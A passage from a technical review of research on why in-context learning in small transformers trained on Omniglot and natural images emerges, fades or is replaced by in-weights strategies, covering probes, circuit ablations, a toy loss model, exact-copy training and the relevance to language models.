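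Singh and colleagues offered this as a guess to test later. It fits results from *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, the study with frequent and rare characters. Chan, Chen and colleagues found that when every context had a match, ICL on Omniglot weakened after a few million steps but never completely disappeared. Each context had two labelled images, one of them irrelevant. ICL didn't fade at all on artificial data with only one labelled image in the context, where copying doesn't have that disadvantage because there is no wrong label to attend to.

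The two experiments also used different data, so the number of context images may not be the whole reason. Chan, Chen and colleagues also could not measure which strategy would have had the lower loss.

### What replaces in-context learning

By 2025, Singh and colleagues had reproduced the transience of in-context learning in a network small enough to analyse in detail. The network has two attention layers with eight heads each, no MLP layers and a fixed, pretrained encoder. They trained it on 12,800 classes, with two labelled images per context.

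ICL appeared early and dominated at first. From about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, the network used both ICL and context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), a hybrid in which it recalls which of the labels in the context belongs to the query. The flip probe showed the balance moving from ICL to CIWL. By the end, the network almost always gave the label it had learned in training.

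This network scored 98.7% on the label-copy probe, where chance is 50%. It scored 0.08% on the IWL probe, which is about ten times chance but still close to zero. Different random seeds changed the timing but not the general course.

ICL faded in the small network even though it has no MLP layers or trainable encoder, the two parts where weight decay had preserved ICL in the 12-layer model. The small network stores what it has learned about the labels mainly in its attention heads.

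The 12-layer model may not end up with pure CIWL. Its score on the IWL probe rose slowly throughout training, so it learned to produce at least some labels without seeing them in the context. The small network also learned much more of this pure IWL when Singh and colleagues added MLP layers and used fewer classes and drawings.

### How the network switches strategy

Singh and colleagues found that ICL and CIWL share the second step of the induction circuit, in which the second layer finds the label position that best matches the query and copies its label. The two strategies differ in what the first layer puts at each label position.

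Under ICL, the first layer copies information from the image just before the label, whereas under CIWL each label position attends mainly to itself. Singh and colleagues think the first layer turns the label into a typical representation of its character under CIWL. This would let the second layer compare the query with a stored character the same way it compares two drawings, but they couldn't check this directly.

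The flip probe shows how this changes the answer. Suppose X was labeled 23 and Y was labeled 24 in training, but the context swaps the two labels and the query is X.

| Strategy | Information at label 24 | Information at label 23 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | The drawing of X before it | The drawing of Y before it | 24 |
| CIWL | What Y usually looks like | What X usually looks like | 23 |

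Several experiments support this account. First, Singh and colleagues found that heads in the second layer of the finished network attended to the correct label regardless of which image was next to it. When they set a head's attention by hand, its output followed the label that received more attention.

The researchers then cut connections between the layers and measured accuracy on the label-copy probe. An attention head's queries and keys determine which positions it attends to, and its values determine what it copies from them.

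| Connection removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.7% |
| From layer 1 directly to the output | 98.5% |
| From layer 1 to layer 2's queries | 95.4% |
| From layer 1 to layer 2's keys | 57.5% |
| From layer 1 to layer 2's values | 59.3% |

The first layer therefore matters almost entirely because it feeds into the second layer's keys and values. This is a little odd, since a one-layer network can learn CIWL just as well. But an induction circuit needs the same connections, so the result makes sense if CIWL shares them with ICL.

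Swapping layers between checkpoints (copies of the network saved at different points in training) gives more direct evidence. Singh and colleagues put the second layer and output weights from the end of training into each earlier checkpoint. After the initial period, when the network had learned little, the hybrids showed ICL or CIWL whenever the original checkpoints did, even though their second layer came from a network that no longer used ICL.

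In the reverse experiment, the researchers combined the first layer from one checkpoint with second layers from later in training. The network then behaved almost as it had at that checkpoint. Changes in the first layer therefore account for the switch from ICL to CIWL, while the second layer stays useful for both.

### How the strategy that wins can help the one that loses

The shared layer may also explain why ICL appears at all. Singh and colleagues trained the small network on data with labels reassigned in every sequence, so only ICL could solve the task. ICL did not develop faster without a competitor. The loss stayed near $\log 2$, the level for guessing between the two labels, for a long time.

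The network learned ICL quickly when its second layer and output weights were copied from the finished CIWL model and kept fixed. But that CIWL model had used ICL earlier in its training, so its second layer could have been left over from ICL.

To rule this out, they trained another network on sequences that CIWL could solve but ICL couldn't. Its second layer also helped a new network learn ICL, but only if they took the layer after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences. Before that, it was presumably not developed enough, and afterwards it had probably become too specialised for CIWL.

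ICL and CIWL probably develop their shared second layer together, since the timing suggests that neither strategy simply builds it for the other. In ordinary training, ICL was already strong after about 3 million sequences, well before training on CIWL alone produced a useful second layer.

How hard it is to learn ICL alone may depend on the network's size or on the task. The larger models that Kapl and colleagues trained on reassigned labels all learned ICL within a million steps, although their task was easier in some ways because each query had four matches and the only labels were 0 and 1. The small network's results show that a competing strategy can help ICL develop, but they don't establish that ICL always needs this help.

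Singh and colleagues also tested other explanations:

- ICL might be a necessary step towards CIWL. When they stopped the first layer from attending to the previous item, ICL never appeared, but CIWL developed almost as usual.
- ICL might appear because the random starting weights happen to contain most of the circuit. They identified three first-layer heads that ICL used, then trained again from the same starting weights with those heads switched off. ICL appeared a little later and faded more slowly.
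- ICL might be able to replace CIWL if the data allow both. They took networks trained only on CIWL and continued with ordinary bursty sequences. ICL appeared if CIWL was still at an early stage, but not once it was fully developed.

The last result may explain why training on fewer classes can prevent ICL. With 1,600 classes and five drawings each, ICL never appeared in the small network, perhaps because CIWL developed too quickly.

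### A toy model of the competition

Singh and colleagues wrote down a small mathematical model in which two strategies share some parts and compete over others. In simplified notation, its loss is

$$L = (E_{\text{ICL}} + \mu)\,E_{\text{CIWL}} + \alpha K$$

The two $E$ terms measure how far each strategy is from working perfectly. $K$ is large only when both strategies have developed the parts they don't share, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty for this. The small number $\mu$ gives ICL a permanent disadvantage.

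Each strategy has three parts and works only if all three are right. ICL and CIWL share two of them, which represent the transformer's second layer. Each strategy has its own third part, which represents what it needs from the first layer. In the simulations, ICL's third part has 20 numbers to learn and CIWL's has 160, so ICL's is faster to learn.

At first the loss hardly moves, because improving one part does little while the others are wrong. As the shared parts improve, both strategies benefit, but ICL is ready first because its own part is smaller. Once $E_{\text{ICL}}$ is close to zero, the loss is about

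$$\mu E_{\text{CIWL}} + \alpha K$$

Improving CIWL still reduces the loss slightly. When CIWL eventually works, $E_{\text{CIWL}}$ is also close to zero, so the first term of the original loss almost disappears whether or not ICL works. The remaining loss comes from having separate parts for ICL and CIWL, and the model reduces it by dropping the ICL part.

If $\mu$ is zero, improving CIWL no longer lowers the loss once ICL works, so the model instead keeps ICL and loses the part of CIWL that is separate from ICL. A small disadvantage at the end of training is therefore enough to eliminate a strategy, even one that is much faster to learn.

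The researchers chose $\mu$, $\alpha$ and the sizes of the parts by hand, so the model's ability to produce transience isn't strong evidence that it is right. More impressively, the simulations showed CIWL briefly getting worse just as ICL was nearly complete, and the researchers then found a similar dip in the real network that they hadn't noticed before. They also inferred from the model that ICL should last if matching were as reliable as recall, and ICL did last when the matching context image was an exact copy of the query.

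Transience may need a different explanation in other settings. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes it in a one-layer transformer that never learns induction heads. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) attributes it to models first learning a simplified version of the memorising solution, which happens to work on new tasks.

### When the usual measurements mislead

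A single checkpoint can give the wrong impression of what a network will do later, and the usual pair of ICL and IWL probes can misidentify what it is doing now. The small network from 2025 does both:

| Stage of training | ICL probe | IWL probe | Label-copy probe | Flip probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL dominates | Above chance | About chance | Lower than at the end | Above 50% |
| ICL and CIWL balance | Above chance | About chance | Above chance | 50% |
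| CIWL dominates | Falls towards chance | 0.08% | 98.7% | Close to 0% |

Judged by only the first two probes, the network seems to learn ICL and then forget the task. Its accuracy on bursty training sequences would show that this interpretation was flawed, but not what had replaced ICL.

The problem in the middle row is less obvious because the ICL score is above chance, but the network follows its stored labels about as often as the context when the two disagree.

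The flip probe can also reveal a decline in ICL earlier than the ICL probe does. In 2023 Singh and colleagues ran a shorter experiment with a fixed, pretrained encoder and 12,800 classes. The ICL probe score did not visibly decline, but the flip probe score rose above 50% and then started to fall. With 1,600 classes, the flip probe score never reached 50%, so even at the peak of ICL the model usually gave the old label when the context contradicted it.

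Testing more checkpoints helps, but the last strategy observed may still not be permanent. When Singh and colleagues added MLP layers to the small network and used five drawings per class, ICL faded and later came back. They based their main analysis on the network without MLP layers partly for this reason.

The number of steps is also a poor way to compare studies. The small network had largely switched to CIWL after 20 million sequences, or 625,000 steps, when each drawing had appeared as the query only about 78 times. The 12-layer model had not yet reached peak ICL after 500,000 steps, when each of its drawings had appeared about 500 times. The studies differ in model size, learning rate and number of classes, so there is no standard point at which to test for transience.

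### Models that reuse their layers

In October 2026, Kapl and colleagues tested whether a model's architecture affects how long ICL lasts. They trained four kinds of transformer on Omniglot for 40 million steps, with four random seeds each. They used only bursty training sequences, kept the labels fixed and applied no weight decay.

Two of the models, one with four layers and one with 12, were dense, meaning that every layer has its own weights and is present from the start. A looped model applied the same four layers three times in a row. A grown model started with four layers and copied its middle four at step 50,000 and again at step 100,000, reaching 12. After each copy, the new layers trained separately.

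In all the models, ICL rose early and then gradually declined. The grown and looped models kept more ICL and had lower IWL scores than the dense 12-layer model. Kapl and colleagues suggest that reusing layers makes it harder for stored labels to displace a strategy based on the context.

The four-layer dense model complicates this explanation. It reuses no layers, yet its ICL and IWL scores were similar to the grown model's, so a model can keep more ICL than the 12-layer dense model without reusing layers. The grown model may have inherited its behaviour from its shallow start, even though it had all 12 layers for 99.75% of training. Kapl and colleagues also say that it seems to inherit both abilities from the four-layer model.

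The looped model is better evidence that reuse matters. It has as many separate layers as the four-layer dense model, so the two have about the same number of weights to store labels in. Its ICL score was similar to the grown model's, but its IWL score was clearly lower. Looping therefore seems to reduce IWL in a way that the number of weights doesn't explain, though it didn't clearly preserve more ICL than four ordinary layers did.

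The four-layer dense model's advantage is also slightly at odds with the 2023 result that depth has no consistent effect. The two don't directly contradict each other, though, because the 2023 study tested for a trend across several depths, with two seeds per setting.

Kapl and colleagues also trained the four kinds of model with labels reassigned in every sequence, this time with eight seeds. The grown, looped and four-layer models all learned ICL earlier than the dense 12-layer model. An early start could help ICL become established before the model has memorised many labels, but on fixed labels the early start could equally be a side effect of whatever makes these models worse at memorising.

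In the published curves for the 40-million-step runs, each point is an average over 51 checkpoints, a window of about 2.5 million steps for most of training. The averaging makes the slow decline easier to see but flattens any short peak. Differences in the height of an early peak are therefore less reliable than differences that last for millions of steps.

The study used only the ICL and IWL probes, so its results don't show whether the looped model stored fewer labels or stored them in a form it could use only when the label was in the context. Running the label-copy probe on the saved checkpoints would distinguish these possibilities. For the grown model, a useful comparison would be a model that gains layers with random weights at the same two steps. If that model kept as much ICL, the shallow start would be responsible, not the copied weights.

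## Repeating the test on CIFAR-100 and other natural images

Almost all the results so far come from Omniglot, whose drawings look more alike within a class than photographs do. Bratulić and colleagues tried the standard bursty sequences on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (objects) and DTD (textures), and found no in-context learning (ICL) on any of them. ICL appeared on all three when they put exact copies of the query image in the context.

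### One copy against three different drawings

Their model is a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer, which trains from random weights on 90% bursty sequences.

They first compared four kinds of bursty sequence on Omniglot:

| Images of the query's class in the context | ICL |
|---|---|
| Three other drawings | Appears, then fades |
| Three copies of the query image | Higher, and fades less |
| One other drawing | None |
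| One copy of the query image | Appears, and fades less than with three other drawings |

Copies didn't lower the model's in-weights learning (IWL) scores. According to *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, one copy gave about the same peak in ICL as three different drawings. One different drawing can sometimes be enough, despite the result in the third row. The two-layer network that Singh and colleagues studied in 2025 learned ICL from one, but its contexts had only two images to choose between instead of eight.

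On the other three datasets, bursty sequences without copies produced no ICL in 500,000 steps. The 2026 paper plots the scores with copies on axes marked up to 85% for the 2-way 4-shot test (chance is 50%) and 45% for the 4-way 2-shot test (chance is 25%). The best scores are presumably close to those values. On Omniglot, the axis for the 4-way test goes up to 90%.

Bratulić and colleagues call these results strong, which is fair for the 2-way test but generous for the 4-way one. If we assume that a model guesses whenever it doesn't find the match, 85% accuracy on the 2-way test means that it finds the match in 70% of sequences, while 45% on the 4-way test means that it does so in only 27%. The 2-way test may be easier partly because it resembles the training contexts, in which two classes appear three times each. In the 4-way test, no class appears more than twice.

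What counts as a "copy" also varies slightly between datasets. The training program leaves the CIFAR-100 photographs unaltered, so a copy matches the query pixel for pixel. It crops Caltech-101 and DTD images at random and may crop each copy differently, so models trained on those two datasets get a little practice at matching images that aren't identical.

### Why copies might help

An induction circuit has to match the query to similar images, and each label has to carry information about the image before it. Bratulić and colleagues argue that neither part is useful without the other, because the model needs the match to find a similar image and the information in the labels to find which one belongs to that image. Improving only one part therefore barely reduces the loss early in training.

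Copies make matching much simpler because the model only has to compare an image's vector with itself, and the same rule works for every image. With different photographs, the encoder must first learn what two pictures of a leopard have in common.

A small model shows how easier matching could also speed up the link. Let $m$ be the strength of the matching and $p$ the strength of the link, and suppose each grows in proportion to the other:

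$$\frac{dm}{dt} = k\,p, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = m$$

Here $k$ measures how easy matching is to learn. After a short initial period, both quantities grow at the rate $\sqrt{k}$, so a 25-fold increase in $k$ makes both grow five times faster, even though copies don't change the link itself.

Speed matters because the model is memorising labels in the meantime. Once it can answer most training sequences from its weights, little error is left to drive the growth of $m$ and $p$. ICL that would otherwise have appeared late may then never appear.

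For direct evidence, Bratulić and colleagues examined attention in a smaller model with three layers and one head per layer. When the model was trained with copies, attention from each label to the preceding image increased during the first 30,000 steps. Without copies, this attention pattern didn't form and the model showed no ICL. On held-out characters, the second layer of the model trained with copies linked labels to images, and the third directed the query's attention to the matching labels, as expected of an induction circuit.

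The model without copies is a slight problem for the argument because its query did attend to context images of its own class, so some matching had developed without the link. Matching may be useful by itself after all, since a model that looks at several drawings of a character has more information to use when it recalls the label. The link would still be the missing part.

These attention patterns accompany ICL but don't show what caused it. A stronger test would be to build the link into a network from the start, train that network on CIFAR-100 without copies, and check whether ICL appears, as it should if the explanation is right.

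Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, come close to this design. They trained a transformer on Meta-Album, a collection of 30 small image datasets from ten domains. They joined each context image and its label into a single vector, so the transformer didn't have to learn which label went with which image. It classifies new photographs from context without any copies. But they also reassigned the labels in every task and used a pretrained encoder, and either could explain this result.

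Another experiment in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* supports the idea that the difficulty is in getting ICL to emerge. The model first trained on Omniglot contexts with three different drawings of the query's character, and later on contexts with only one. ICL persisted after the change, even though training with one different drawing from the start produces no ICL. It collapsed only when the contexts no longer included the query's class.

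### Whether copies make in-context learning last

Singh and colleagues also used exact copies, but for a different reason. They suspected that ICL fades because copying stays slightly less reliable than recall, so they trained their two-layer network on Omniglot contexts in which the matching image was the query image itself. Each character still had 20 drawings, so memorising was as hard as before.

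ICL then lasted. On the flip probe, the network came to follow the context every time and kept doing so. With the same change, a 12-layer model also showed no sign of losing ICL. This is weaker evidence, because the 12-layer model trained without copies had lost only part of its ICL by the end of the run.

Bratulić and colleagues therefore credit copies mainly with helping ICL to begin, while Singh and colleagues credit them with removing a lasting disadvantage, though copies could have both effects.

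But in the three-layer model that Bratulić and colleagues used to study attention, ICL faded despite the copies. Attention from the query to the correct labels also declined, and the model came to resemble the one trained without copies.

The training mixture might explain the conflict. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, every sequence has a match. In the mixture that Bratulić and colleagues use, a tenth of the sequences have none, so the model eventually has to learn the labels and can then use them on the other 90%. If the two strategies compete for capacity in a small network, the network can do without ICL. The networks also differ in other ways, including their encoders and the number of training classes (12,800 against 1,600). Training the three-layer model with a copy in every sequence would show whether the mixture is responsible.

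### Does a harder weights task favour the context?

Bratulić and colleagues also claim that a model is more likely to learn from the context when the labels are harder to memorise. In their simplest test, they trained models without copies for 250,000 steps, varying the number of Omniglot classes from 200 to 1,600. ICL was poor and unstable with up to 600 classes. It was much better with 1,000, though some runs still failed, and strong and stable with 1,600.

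This agrees with what Chan and colleagues found in 2022. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports a similar pattern on artificial data. Transformers trained on few different tasks memorised them immediately, those trained on a moderate number generalised at first and then memorised, and those trained on many often kept generalising.

IWL scores rose more slowly with more classes, and Bratulić and colleagues take this as a sign that the in-weights task was harder. Learning to copy could also have slowed the rise, even if the in-weights task was no harder, because a model that copies gets most training sequences right without memorising anything. Training on sequences without a match, first with 200 classes and then with 1,600, would measure how hard memorising is when copying can't help.

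The second test changed labels instead of the number of classes. In 20% of sequences, the researchers gave the query a label that belongs to another class. If the query's class was in the context, they changed its label there too. In-context learning then appeared even with only 200 classes.

Label swapping does more than make memorising harder, though. In a bursty sequence with swapped labels, the context is right and the weights are wrong. A model that relies on its weights can do no better than give the usual label a probability of 0.8 and spread the rest over the other 199, for an average loss of

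$$-0.8\log 0.8 - 0.2\log\frac{0.2}{199} \approx 1.56$$

A model that copies can reach near-zero loss on the same sequences, so label swapping is a mild form of few-shot meta-training.

*Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* reports a cleaner version, with wrong labels only in the sequences without a match, where copying can't help. With 600 classes, more of this noise still raised ICL scores and lowered IWL scores. Because the noise doesn't reward copying, this is probably the best evidence that difficulty matters in its own right.

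In the most extreme version of the task, every drawing is its own class. The researchers used 3,600 drawings of 200 characters. The model showed no ICL when each character was a class, but it showed strong and stable ICL when each drawing was a class.

The images are the same, so their complexity can't explain the difference, but several other things changed along with the difficulty. There were 18 times as many classes. Each class had only one image, so any match in the context was a version of the query image. The models with one class per drawing also trained only on sequences with a match, in larger batches and at a higher learning rate. Singh and colleagues also saw ICL last when every sequence contained a copy of the query image, so the stability may have little to do with difficulty.

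The effect of unequal class frequencies is similarly hard to isolate. With about 7,200 drawings in each training set, ICL was better with a Zipfian distribution than with equally frequent classes. But the Zipfian set also had more classes (992 versus 400), which by itself favours ICL.

Bratulić and colleagues also tried their methods on recordings of brain activity from people imagining movements of their hands or feet. Each dataset has three to seven classes. They trained the model on four datasets and gave it a 3-way 3-shot test on a fifth, where chance is 33.3%. Training with bursty sequences alone left accuracy at chance. On the dataset with the best results, label swapping raised accuracy to 38.8%, and adding copies raised it to 47.7%. The final scores on the other two test datasets were 37.6% and 39.7%. The imagined movements in the dataset with the best results also appear in the training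 datasets, so that test measures transfer to new people and equipment more than to new classes.

ICL didn't appear on the photographs, although they should be harder than Omniglot characters to classify from the weights, which should favour ICL. Bratulić and colleagues answer that photographs are also harder to match, and that the relative difficulty of the two strategies matters. This is reasonable, but without a separate measure of difficulty, the explanation can fit almost any result. Ku and colleagues' method of adding up each strategy's loss over training would provide one for CIFAR-100.

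The IWL probe isn't a good substitute because it uses photographs that the model hasn't trained on, while competition during training depends on the training loss. A model could memorize the 43,200 CIFAR-100 training photographs, leaving little error for ICL to reduce, and still do badly on new ones.

### Pretrained encoders

A pretrained encoder makes it easier both to recognise a class and to match two images of it. In experiments by Bratulić and colleagues, it helped recognition more than matching. Models with pretrained encoders learned the labels quickly, and ICL didn't emerge.

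This doesn't happen with every pretrained encoder. Singh and colleagues' two-layer network used an encoder pretrained on ImageNet and still learned ICL on Omniglot, but only when it had enough classes and drawings to memorise.

Braccaioli and colleagues also used a fixed encoder pretrained on ImageNet. Their model reached 79.0% on a 5-way 5-shot test with CIFAR-100 classes, where chance is 20%. The labels 1 to 5 stood for different classes in each task, so the model could not memorise what they meant. A pretrained encoder therefore seems to block in-context learning only when it makes a fixed set of labels quick to learn. The 79.0% can't be compared with the scores from encoders trained from scratch, partly because ImageNet contains some of the same classes as CIFAR-100.

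### Too few classes, or images that are too complicated?

Bratulić and colleagues infer from the failures on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 and DTD that bursty sequences don't provide enough signal to learn matching when the images are complex. But those datasets also have very few classes:

| Images | Training classes | Training images per class | ICL without copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 200 to 600 | 18 | Little or none |
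| Omniglot | 1,000 | 18 | In most runs |
| Omniglot | 1,600 | 18 | Yes |
| DTD | 37 | About 108 | None |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 | 540 | None |
| Caltech-101 | 91 | Mostly about 50 or fewer | None |
| ImageNet | 15 | 250 | None |
| ImageNet | 50, 100 or 950 | 100 | None |

If Omniglot with 200 classes gives little or no ICL, there is no reason to expect any from 80 classes of any kind of image. We can therefore learn almost nothing about photographs from the failure on CIFAR-100, because drawings with so few classes would probably have failed too.

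Separating the two explanations requires drawings and photographs with the same number of classes. The comparison would use Omniglot with 37, 80 and 91 classes and a photographic dataset with 1,000 or more, but the 2025 version includes neither.

The ImageNet experiments in the 2026 version partly fill the gap. With 950 ImageNet classes, bursty sequences alone still produced no ICL, but copies did. The closest Omniglot experiment, with 1,000 classes, usually produced ICL without copies. Having too few classes can't explain this difference, so something about the ImageNet data does seem to make ICL harder to learn.

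The ImageNet result could be bad luck, since it averages only three runs and even the Omniglot runs with 1,000 classes sometimes failed. If a third of runs fail at that number of classes, all three would fail about 4% of the time. More importantly, the ImageNet runs had 100 training images per class instead of 18, larger images, and random cropping, flipping and rotation. Any of these could make matching harder, even if using photographs does not. Using 18 photographs from each of 950 classes, at the Omniglot image size and without random alterations, would remove most of these differences.

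The ImageNet experiments also don't explain the results on the smaller datasets. Image complexity can prevent ICL even with many classes, and a small number of classes can prevent it even with simple images. CIFAR-100 has both complex images and few classes, and either might have been enough to prevent ICL.

Copies produced ICL despite both problems. Even with 15 ImageNet classes, ICL appeared when 80% of the bursty sequences used copies, and it became stronger when the researchers also swapped labels in 10% of sequences. Label swapping without copies gave only weak ICL. These results show that having few classes does not always prevent ICL. It would be useful to test Omniglot with 80 classes and copies, because comparing its score with CIFAR-100's would show how much the photographs themselves reduce ICL.

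Braccaioli and colleagues add a reason to doubt that the number of classes works only by making labels harder to memorise. They compared three sizes of Meta-Album and tested each model on CIFAR-100 classes:

| Training set | Change from the row above | 5-way 5-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | – | 60.5% |
| Mini | More classes, same number of images per class | 79.0% |
| Extended | Same classes, more images in some of them | 76.3% |

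Adding more classes helped a great deal, but adding more images per class didn't. The model had no fixed labels to memorise, so the extra classes must have helped in some way other than slowing memorisation, presumably by teaching the transformer to compare a wider variety of images. In the Omniglot experiments, more classes could improve ICL in both ways. Extra images per class can still help a little, since the Extended set did slightly better than Mini on some of the other test datasets.

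### From matching copies to matching classes

A model trained on copies could solve its bursty sequences by finding the context image identical to the query, without any notion of a class. On the ICL probe, however, the context contains other images of the query's class and no copy of the query. A model that could match only identical images would score at chance, which is 50% on the 2-way test and 25% on the 4-way test. Scores clearly above chance therefore show that the model can also match images that are similar but not identical.

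The encoder probably allows a matching rule learned on copies to work on different images of a held-out class. During training, the transformer learns to match nearly equal vectors, while the fixed labels push the encoder to give images of the same class similar vectors. If the encoder also does this to some extent for new classes, the transformer can match their images too. ICL on held-out classes would then depend partly on in-weights learning, although the labels themselves come from the context.

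In the Omniglot experiment with one class per drawing, the training never indicates that two drawings show the same character, and some labels require the encoder to tell such drawings apart. Yet ICL on held-out characters was very strong. Similar shape therefore seems to be enough for drawings, perhaps with help from the random crops and flips in training. Photographs of the same class look less alike, so ICL on them may depend more on the labels. Training on CIFAR-100 with one class per photograph would test this.

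A model that gets better at matching photographs may still be matching them by colour or background. Two pictures of sharks are likely to share a lot of blue, and most pairs of classes in the probe come from different superclasses, so colour may often be enough to tell them apart. A simple control would be to match the same test images by raw pixels or by the vectors from an untrained encoder. If either method scored nearly as well as the transformer, the model would have learned from copies how to look up labels but very little about classes.

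*Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026) suggests that in-context image classifiers can develop something more general. It finds a small set of directions in a model's internal vectors that many image-classification tasks share. Straight boundaries can separate the classes in the space these directions span, and the model uses this space to attend to similar examples in the context. It is not yet known whether training on copies produces such a space, but the same analysis could test this. Pairs of related classes, such as roses and tulips, would be better for the test because colour and background help less in telling them apart.

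Training on a mix of copies and different photographs would probably prepare the model for the probe better than training on copies alone. The ImageNet runs already use such a mix, with ordinary bursty sequences making up a fifth of the bursty data. Bratulić and colleagues report that the mix gives slightly better and more stable results. A further experiment could remove the copies once the link has formed, much as the earlier experiment reduced the number of drawings. If ICL persisted on different photographs alone, copies would be needed only to start it.

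## How far the results carry to language models and people

A model passes the ICL probe by finding the context images that match the query and copying their label. Language models do something similar with some prompts, but they also follow instructions, imitate a style and work out whom a pronoun refers to. How far the Omniglot results apply to these abilities depends on how closely the abilities resemble matching and copying.

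### Matching and copying is a small part of using a prompt

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue that researchers should look beyond few-shot examples. The objection comes partly from inside the field, since Chan and Singh, who led the main Omniglot studies, are among the authors. They count a task as a kind of in-context learning (ICL) whenever the best predictor that sees the context beats the best one that doesn't:

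$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi^*(o_1,\dots,o_t))\big] < \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi^*(o_t,t))\big]$$

Here $o_t$ is the current item, $\pi^*$ is the best predictor given its input, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. (The paper prints the two sides the other way round, apparently by mistake.) Making a verb agree with its subject and repeating a number after a delay both meet this definition.

Few-shot labelling is the special case of in-context learning in which every example shows the same relation between an input and an output. Omniglot covers only part of this case, because its labels have to be learned one class at a time. Knowing that one character is labelled 0 doesn't help a model label a character that isn't in the context. If the examples pair countries with their capitals, a model can infer the rule and answer for a country that isn't among them, but no Omniglot probe tests this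 ability.

Lampinen and colleagues also distinguish between what a model can learn, how it receives the information, and how it uses that information. Held-out characters test only whether the model can learn something new. The information always comes as labelled images, and the model always uses it to label another image. A language model can also learn a task from a description and, in simple cases, apply a rule learned on numbers to other things.

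Following instructions and learning from examples may share few mechanisms. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study of the attention heads that carry information about the task. It found mostly different heads for instructions and for examples, with some overlap. Knowing when induction heads form may therefore not be enough to work out when a model learns to follow instructions.

Language models may also use examples differently. According to *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights*, small transformers trained on controlled stimuli mostly compared a new item directly with the examples in the context. Transformers trained on natural language relied much more on simple rules, and this reliance was stronger in larger models. Pretraining the small transformers on data with a sparse, rule-like structure also made them rely more on rules. Training data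 therefore affects both whether a model uses the context and how it generalises from it, but the ICL probe measures only whether the model uses the context.

The distinction between in-context learning and in-weights learning (IWL) is rough. Singh and colleagues (2023) warn that in-context learning can depend partly on information in the weights, and that behaviour resembling IWL may still use the context crudely, for example by repeating recent labels. This matters more for language models, which use knowledge about words stored in their weights for nearly every prompt.

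There is good evidence, though, that language models use a similar lookup for prompts with arbitrary labels. Gao and Gao traced it in Qwen3-4B to about 20 attention heads that store the classes of the examples and about 90 later heads that match the query against them. When they changed the class of a sentence, about 60% of the effect on the answer passed through the later heads. If no label in the prompt has appeared twice, the later heads attend mostly to the start of the prompt and favour no label.

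Gao and Gao's account covers only sorting sentences into two classes, not instructions, long-form tasks or prompts with many classes. Omniglot is therefore a reasonable model of how language models handle arbitrary labels, but there is much less reason to trust it as a model of prompting in general.

### An easy benchmark

Omniglot is also an old and easy benchmark. *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) introduced a dataset of printed characters as a harder replacement, because recent methods were almost perfect on Omniglot, so it could hardly drive further progress.

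Lake and colleagues meant Omniglot to be a harder test than recognition alone. They released it with five tasks for a single model: recognising a new character from one example, breaking a drawing into pen strokes, drawing new examples of a character, inventing characters to fit an alphabet, and inventing characters freely. Their own program, which represents each character as a procedure for drawing it, had an error rate of 3.3% on the recognition task, and about 4% when it had learned from only five alphabets. Judges could tell its drawings from people's only 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

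By 2019 most researchers had worked on only one of the Omniglot challenge's five tasks, recognition, and usually on its easier version. Nobody had tested a new model on all five. The studies of in-context learning use a still narrower task, choosing between two or four characters.

A more worrying possibility is that a model hardly needs the labels in the context. Huang, Larochelle and Lacoste-Julien (2019), in *Are Few-Shot Learning Benchmarks too Simple?*, tested this by hiding them:

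1. They trained an image encoder in the usual way, with labels.
2. At test time, they gave it the context images without labels and sorted the images into clusters by similarity.
3. They used the true labels only to give each cluster the name that fitted it best.
4. They assigned each query to a cluster and checked its name.

The next table compares this method with prototypical networks, which use the labels throughout. The last two datasets contain ImageNet photographs for few-shot tests.

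| Dataset | Test | With labels | Labels only name the clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot | 5-way 5-shot | 99.7% | 99.1% |
| Omniglot | 20-way 5-shot | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| tieredImageNet | 5-way 5-shot | 84.0% | 75.4% |
| miniImageNet | 5-way 5-shot | 80.5% | 69.9% |

On Omniglot, hiding the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The encoder can already group characters, including new ones, so the labels are needed only to name the groups.

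This doesn't invalidate the ICL probe, because a model still needs the labels to know which group is 0. A model that groups the images perfectly but ignores the labels scores 50% on a 2-way probe. But the context has to supply very little information. Naming $N$ groups takes $\log_2 N!$ bits, which is about 61 bits for 20 classes, about 4.6 for four, and one for the two classes in a 2-way probe.

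Huang and colleagues describe a task in which the images vary in shape, colour and border, and only the labels show which of these matters. A model then has to learn from the context what counts as a match. This probe would be closer to what people usually mean by learning from examples, and it could keep the random labels that make the ICL probe work.

The best defence of Omniglot is that a test of strategy needs an easy task. Suppose a model uses the context in a share $w$ of sequences, picks the right match with probability $m$ when it does, and otherwise guesses. Its score on a 2-way probe is

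$$wm + \frac{1-w}{2}$$

A model could score 75% by matching perfectly but using the context only half the time, or by always using the context but matching correctly only 75% of the time. If matching is nearly perfect, $w$ can be calculated from the score. Poor vision would make the score much harder to interpret, as happens with photographs.

This defence works for finding out which strategy a trained model uses, but it is weaker for explaining why the model came to use it, because the ease of matching helps determine that. Ordinary bursty training fails on natural images, which suggests that the balance between in-context and in-weights learning found on Omniglot partly reflects how alike two drawings of a character are. An easy task also can't rank models that all score close to 100%, and a high score on it is no evidence that a model would learn well from harder examples. The original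 Omniglot test, with 20 similar characters from one alphabet, would be a useful intermediate step.

### From pictures to language

Singh and colleagues brought the experiment closer to language in 2023 by replacing the images with word vectors from four sizes of the LLaMA language model, clustering each size's vectors in two ways. ICL didn't emerge in every run, but wherever it did, it later faded. It also peaked lower and faded sooner than on Omniglot, which they expected because there were only 16,000 vectors to memorise instead of 32,000 drawings.

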